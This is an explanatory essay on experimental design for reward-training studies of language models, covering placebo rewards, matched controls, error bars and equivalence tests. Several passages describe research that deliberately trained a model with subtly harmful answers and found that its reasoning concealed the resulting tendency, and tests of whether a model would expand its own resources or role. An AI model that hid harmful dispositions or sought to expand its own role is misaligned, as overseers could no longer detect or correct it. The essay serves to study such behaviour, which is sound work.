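Suppose a team trains a chatbot with a reward model that scores honesty. The team can start by asking why the chatbot's score on an honesty test might rise even if the reward model had learned nothing about honesty. Training of any kind might teach the chatbot to finish its answers, the judge might mistake long answers for honest ones, or a bad prompt might have lowered the untrained chatbot's score. Each explanation needs a different control.

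Epidemiologists have a similar problem because they often can't assign treatments at random. One of their tools is the negative control, a variable that can't have the effect in question. If it seems to have the effect anyway, something else must be producing the result. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say that a valid negative control must have no causal link to the outcome and must be subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces.

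A placebo reward has to meet the same two conditions. The second is harder to meet, and researchers seldom argue that their control meets it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the biases of the original variable.

### What each placebo removes

A constant reward is a poor placebo in GRPO, because a group of equal rewards gives GRPO no learning signal and the run ends with essentially the untreated model. In offline RL, a constant reward does train a policy.

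A random reward still produces GRPO updates, but from a different mix of questions than a correct reward does. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups, and the correct reward then gives no training signal because every answer scores the same. Coin flips give all 16 answers the same reward in only about 3 groups in 100,000. The random-reward run therefore keeps changing the model on easy questions that the correct-reward run often skips.

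Shuffling the real rewards solves this problem. The experimenters score the 16 answers as usual, then randomly reassign the rewards among them. Each group keeps the same rewards, but they no longer depend on which answers are right. With a reward model, shuffling also preserves the spread of the scores, which affects how fast a policy learns. Some information remains, because a group's rewards still reflect how hard the question is.

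Training with reversed rewards tests whether the reward labels affect the result at all. If a policy does as well with reversed rewards as with correct ones, as ATAC did on hopper-medium, something other than the labels is guiding it. If it does much worse, the labels matter, but the gap between the two runs overstates what correct rewards add. A reversed reward isn't strictly a placebo, because it contains all the original information with the opposite sign, so the gap also includes the harm it does.

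Li and colleagues used zero, random and reversed rewards side by side, which is safer than relying on one placebo. Differences between placebos can also help explain a result. On the hopper task, a constant reward beat a zero reward, which suggested that the length of the recordings was affecting the outcome.

The same idea works for interventions other than rewards. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that when a model reasoned before answering, the reasoning kept a harmful tendency out of its answers. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of meaningless filler. The filler hid roughly half as much of the tendency as the real reasoning did, although this estimate is uncertain.

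### Keeping everything else equal

Kaplan had deliberately created the harmful tendency by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so Kaplan mainly compared this model with a copy fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct answers refused 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful answers refused 62.3%.

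The harmful answers seem to lower the score by 24.8 points compared with the original model, but by 16.3 compared with the matched copy. The test had only 35 requests, so chance could explain the 8.5-point difference, but without the matched copy nobody could have separated it from the other 16.3 points.

An experiment with a placebo arm still needs an untreated arm. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a model that had control over their rewards with "yoked" copies that got uninformative rewards. The copies with control later gained 3.24 points more, but this comparison alone can't show whether control helped them or the lack of it harmed the others.

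A third group did no reward learning. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than this group, and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (95% interval from −0.22 to 1.50). The yoked training therefore did little or no net harm, and most of the difference between the yoked copies and the copies with control was a benefit of control.

The arms should also get the same tuning, the same number of runs and the same rule for choosing which saved model to report. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of eight runs will be about 4.3 points above the average by luck alone. A team that reports its best real run next to a single placebo run will usually find an effect, even if the reward does nothing.

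### Which check finds which cause

| Cause of the insensitivity | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| Biased data: staying close to the recordings already gives good behaviour | Train on zero, random and reversed rewards, and drop tasks where the score barely falls |
| Strong prior ability: almost any training brings out a skill the model already has | Train with random or shuffled rewards over several seeds, on more than one model family |
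| Understated baseline: the untreated model scores too low | Retest it with the best simple prompt, in the same set-up as the trained model |
| Contaminated test: the model has seen the questions | Use questions written after its training data, and check whether it can complete old ones from their opening words |
| Biased judge: the judge favours length or formatting | Reward that feature alone, and compare answers that match on it |
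| Over-flexible probe: the probe can learn almost anything | Give it random labels, and run it on an untrained network |

These checks can't replace one another. For example, a random reward won't reveal that a judge favours long answers, so the honesty team would also need a length-only reward.

A team can retest its baseline, look for contamination and swap the judge without new training. These checks take much less time than a full set of placebo runs, so it makes sense to do them first.

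### How much difference chance can make

Once the runs are finished, the team has to decide whether the real and placebo scores differ by more than luck would produce. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. For a score p on n questions, each marked right or wrong,

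standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 questions and a score of 70%, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points. For the difference between two independent runs, the squared errors add up:

√(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 5.7 points. Two equally good models would differ by more than that only one time in twenty. This margin doesn't include any variation between training seeds.

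An experiment will miss a real difference of 5.7 points about half the time, because chance will put the measured gap below the margin. For an 80% chance of detection, the real difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors, which is 8.1 points here.

In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, the model trained with the learned reward won 58% of 500 comparisons with the starting model, and the one trained on length alone won 56%. The margin of error for the difference is 6.1 points, so the learned reward could be anywhere from about 4 points worse than the length reward to about 8 points better. The whole gain from standard training was only 8 points. Singhal and colleagues tested whether each model beat the starting model, which both did, but didn't test the two against each other.

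The two results are therefore consistent with length explaining nearly all of the gain or only a little of it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test had too few questions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

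An equivalence test can show that any difference between two arms is too small to matter, although no finite experiment can show that they are exactly equal. The method comes from drug testing, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. They then test whether the true difference is below the margin's upper limit and, separately, whether it is above the lower limit. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those limits.

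With a margin of 5 points, the WebGPT comparison is undetermined, because its 90% interval of about −3 to 7 includes zero and extends past the margin. A result can also be both significant and equivalent. If a very large test gave an interval of 1 to 3 points, the two arms would differ, but by too little to matter.

Singhal's other two datasets strengthen the case for length. The learned reward was 2 points ahead on WebGPT and 1 point behind on both Stack and RLCD, so the average difference is zero. Pooling the three sets of 500 prompts narrows the 90% interval to about ±2.9 points, well inside a 5-point margin. On average, the length reward matched the learned one, according to these judges. This conclusion is still provisional because nobody set the margin in advance and the calculation ignores variation between training runs.

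The margin has to come from outside the data, or researchers could widen it until the result passes. In medicine it can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain rated on a 100-millimetre line, where patients say they feel slightly better once their rating changes by 9 millimetres. The honesty team could ask how many points of improvement would justify the cost of collecting honesty judgments.

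When nobody knows what size of effect matters, the margin can be based on the original study. Lakens describes a replication of a study in which exposure to organic food had made people's moral judgments harsher. The replicators set the margin at 0.384 points on a seven-point scale, the effect that the original study, with about 21 people per group, would have had a 33% chance of detecting. Their own groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22, close enough to reject an effect that large.

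Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. Lakens's formula for 80% power gives the number of observations per arm:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / margin²

If two independent runs both have a true score of 70%, reliably showing that they are equivalent to within 5 points takes about 1,440 questions, and to within 3 points about 4,000. With 500 questions, the test can reliably establish equivalence only to within about 8.5 points. That margin is wider than the 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards on MATH-500, so a test of this size can't reliably show that a placebo matches the real reward.

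### What pairing and more runs gain

Researchers can often reduce the margin of error without writing new questions. The same questions are usually hard for both models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels some of the random variation from the choice of questions. Some of the remaining variation arises because a model's answers differ between attempts, and averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces it.

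*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging reduce the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For two models that score around 50%, that difference is 11 points with a plain comparison, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For 500 questions and a score of 70%, pairing would cut the margin of error from 5.7 points to about 4.0. On MATH-500, the noise from the choice of questions is typically less than half as large as the noise from sampling answers, so averaging enough answers to each question could bring the margin below 2 points.

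Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers vary less, because this changes the model under test and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't remove.

Rewording a question several times adds less information than asking several different questions. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each, and based the error estimates on 30 independent questions instead of 180. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the relatedness of questions on the same passage tripled the standard error.

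None of these methods accounts for variation between training seeds. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with a real, repeatable difference in ability. On one question-answering test, Wang found more significant differences between such pairs than chance would explain. A significant result from one run per arm is therefore evidence that those two models differ, but not yet that the rewards used to train them caused the difference.

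Only more runs can narrow the margin of error on the difference between arms. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% margin is 8.3 points with one run per arm, about 3.7 with five and about 2.6 with ten. With only a few runs, the margin is somewhat wider than these figures because the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs.

Placebo runs may need more repeats than real ones, because random rewards gave much less predictable results than correct rewards in several studies. If placebo scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and real ones 2, six runs of each give a standard error of 4.2 points on the difference between their means. Splitting the same 12 runs into nine placebo and three real reduces it to 3.5.

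### Points or a share of the gain

There are two common ways to report a placebo result. With T for the treated score, P for the placebo score and U for the untreated score, the difference is T − P, and the share of the gain that the placebo reproduces is

share = (P − U) / (T − U)

An error in the untreated score changes only the share. In Shao and colleagues' paper, T is 78.5 and P is 70.8. The table uses four scores that different researchers measured for the same untreated model.

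| Untreated score | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards | Share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 74% | 7.7 |
| 64.3 | 14.2 | 6.5 | 46% | 7.7 |
| 68.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 23% | 7.7 |
| 72.2 | 6.3 | −1.4 | −22% | 7.7 |

Random rewards appear to reproduce three quarters of the gain or none of it, depending on the prompt. These shares are rough, but whether a placebo "nearly matches" a treatment clearly depends on the starting score.

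The 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards is more stable, but an unsuitable test can distort it too. If the checking program can't parse many of the untreated model's answers, and correct rewards fix this more completely than random ones do, then part of the difference would come from formatting. Retesting each trained model with the prompt that suits it best would show whether the difference remains.

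The difference between the two runs is 7.7 points, with a margin of error of 5.4 points if we treat the runs as independent and ignore variation between seeds. Correct rewards probably do add something here, but the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

### Ceilings and positive controls

A test that is too easy can hide a real effect. For example, on a test of 500 questions, the treated and placebo models might both answer all of the easiest 90% correctly. On the hardest 10%, the treated model might get 40% right and the placebo model 20%. Their total scores would then be 94% and 92%. This 2-point difference has a margin of error of 3.2 points, so it is not statistically significant, even though the treatment doubled success on the hard questions. If all 500 questions were hard, the same success rates would give a 20-point difference with a margin of error of 5.5 points.

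Safety tests often have this problem, because developers have already trained their models to pass them. Kaplan's unmodified model declined to expand its own resources or role on 95.6% of prompts, so a treatment could raise that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

A positive control is an arm with a change that should definitely affect the score, and it shows whether the test can detect anything. Kaplan's positive control was the model trained entirely on harmful answers, which scored 12 points below the one trained on correct answers. If the two had scored the same, the test could not have supported any claim that a weaker treatment was harmless. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that push an effect towards zero, and that positive controls may detect them better.

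A suitable positive control for the honesty team might be a chatbot trained on answers that people have checked for honesty. This training should produce about as large a gain as the team hopes to find, because a test that detects a 30-point gain may still miss a 3-point gain.

Kaplan also ran the reverse check by asking the same model every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is then zero, so a sound test should show a difference only about 5% of the time. On the questions about the model expanding its own role, the test showed a difference in 2 of 40 cases, or 5%.

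### When a check passes

Kaplan's test had therefore passed both controls, but it still missed a large effect. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model scored only 1.2 points below the one trained on correct answers. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.2 to 1.4, so the two models counted as equivalent under a 5-point margin. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning and asked the same questions, the difference grew to 30.4 points.

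The equivalence result was correct for the condition Kaplan had tested, which had reasoning on. It didn't hold with reasoning off, and operators routinely turn reasoning off to save time and money. The positive control hadn't revealed the problem because training only on harmful answers had an effect large enough to appear even with reasoning on. Testing several proportions of harmful answers helped. With reasoning off, the drop grew steadily from 4.7 points at 25% harmful answers to 42.9 at 100%, which makes a chance result unlikely.

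A placebo can also look inert because two effects cancel. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that biases in opposite directions can hide each other by producing a result near zero. Suppose training on random rewards stops a model from repeating itself, which raises its score by 8 points, but also makes its reasoning drift, which lowers the score by 8. The placebo model then scores the same as the untreated one, so training on random rewards seems to do nothing. If the real reward prevents the drift, the treated model scores 8 points higher than both, and the team may conclude that the reward taught it something new when the gain actually comes from less repetition.

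Failing a check isn't conclusive either. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that a negative control can show an effect because of a bias that doesn't affect the main result. A random reward that raises one model's score might do so through a behavior that plays no part in the real reward's effect. Comparing which questions each arm newly solves, as well as the total scores, can help show whether the two rewards work in the same way.

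### What to report

The survey by Gupta and Joshi ends with a reporting protocol for RLVR that covers many of these problems. Under this protocol, researchers should include random-reward and format-reward baselines, use more than one model family and tests newer than the model, and check for contamination. They should also report several seeds or the variation between runs, and give results for both the final and the best saved model, so that readers can see how much choosing the best one contributed.

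The protocol also includes success rates for both one attempt and several attempts, because training can raise one rate and lower the other. Researchers should also measure the checker's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

A few more practices come from other fields. Bots and colleagues recommend stating in advance which bias a control is meant to detect, the direction of that bias, and what will count as a null result. Miller suggests publishing the number of questions, the standard errors and the paired differences between models. Kaplan reports the smallest change each comparison could reliably detect and, where a comparison shows no change, how large an undetected change could be.

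Gupta and Joshi's protocol doesn't require a margin within which two arms count as equal. Researchers who plan to claim that a placebo matches the real reward should add one and publish it before they see the scores.
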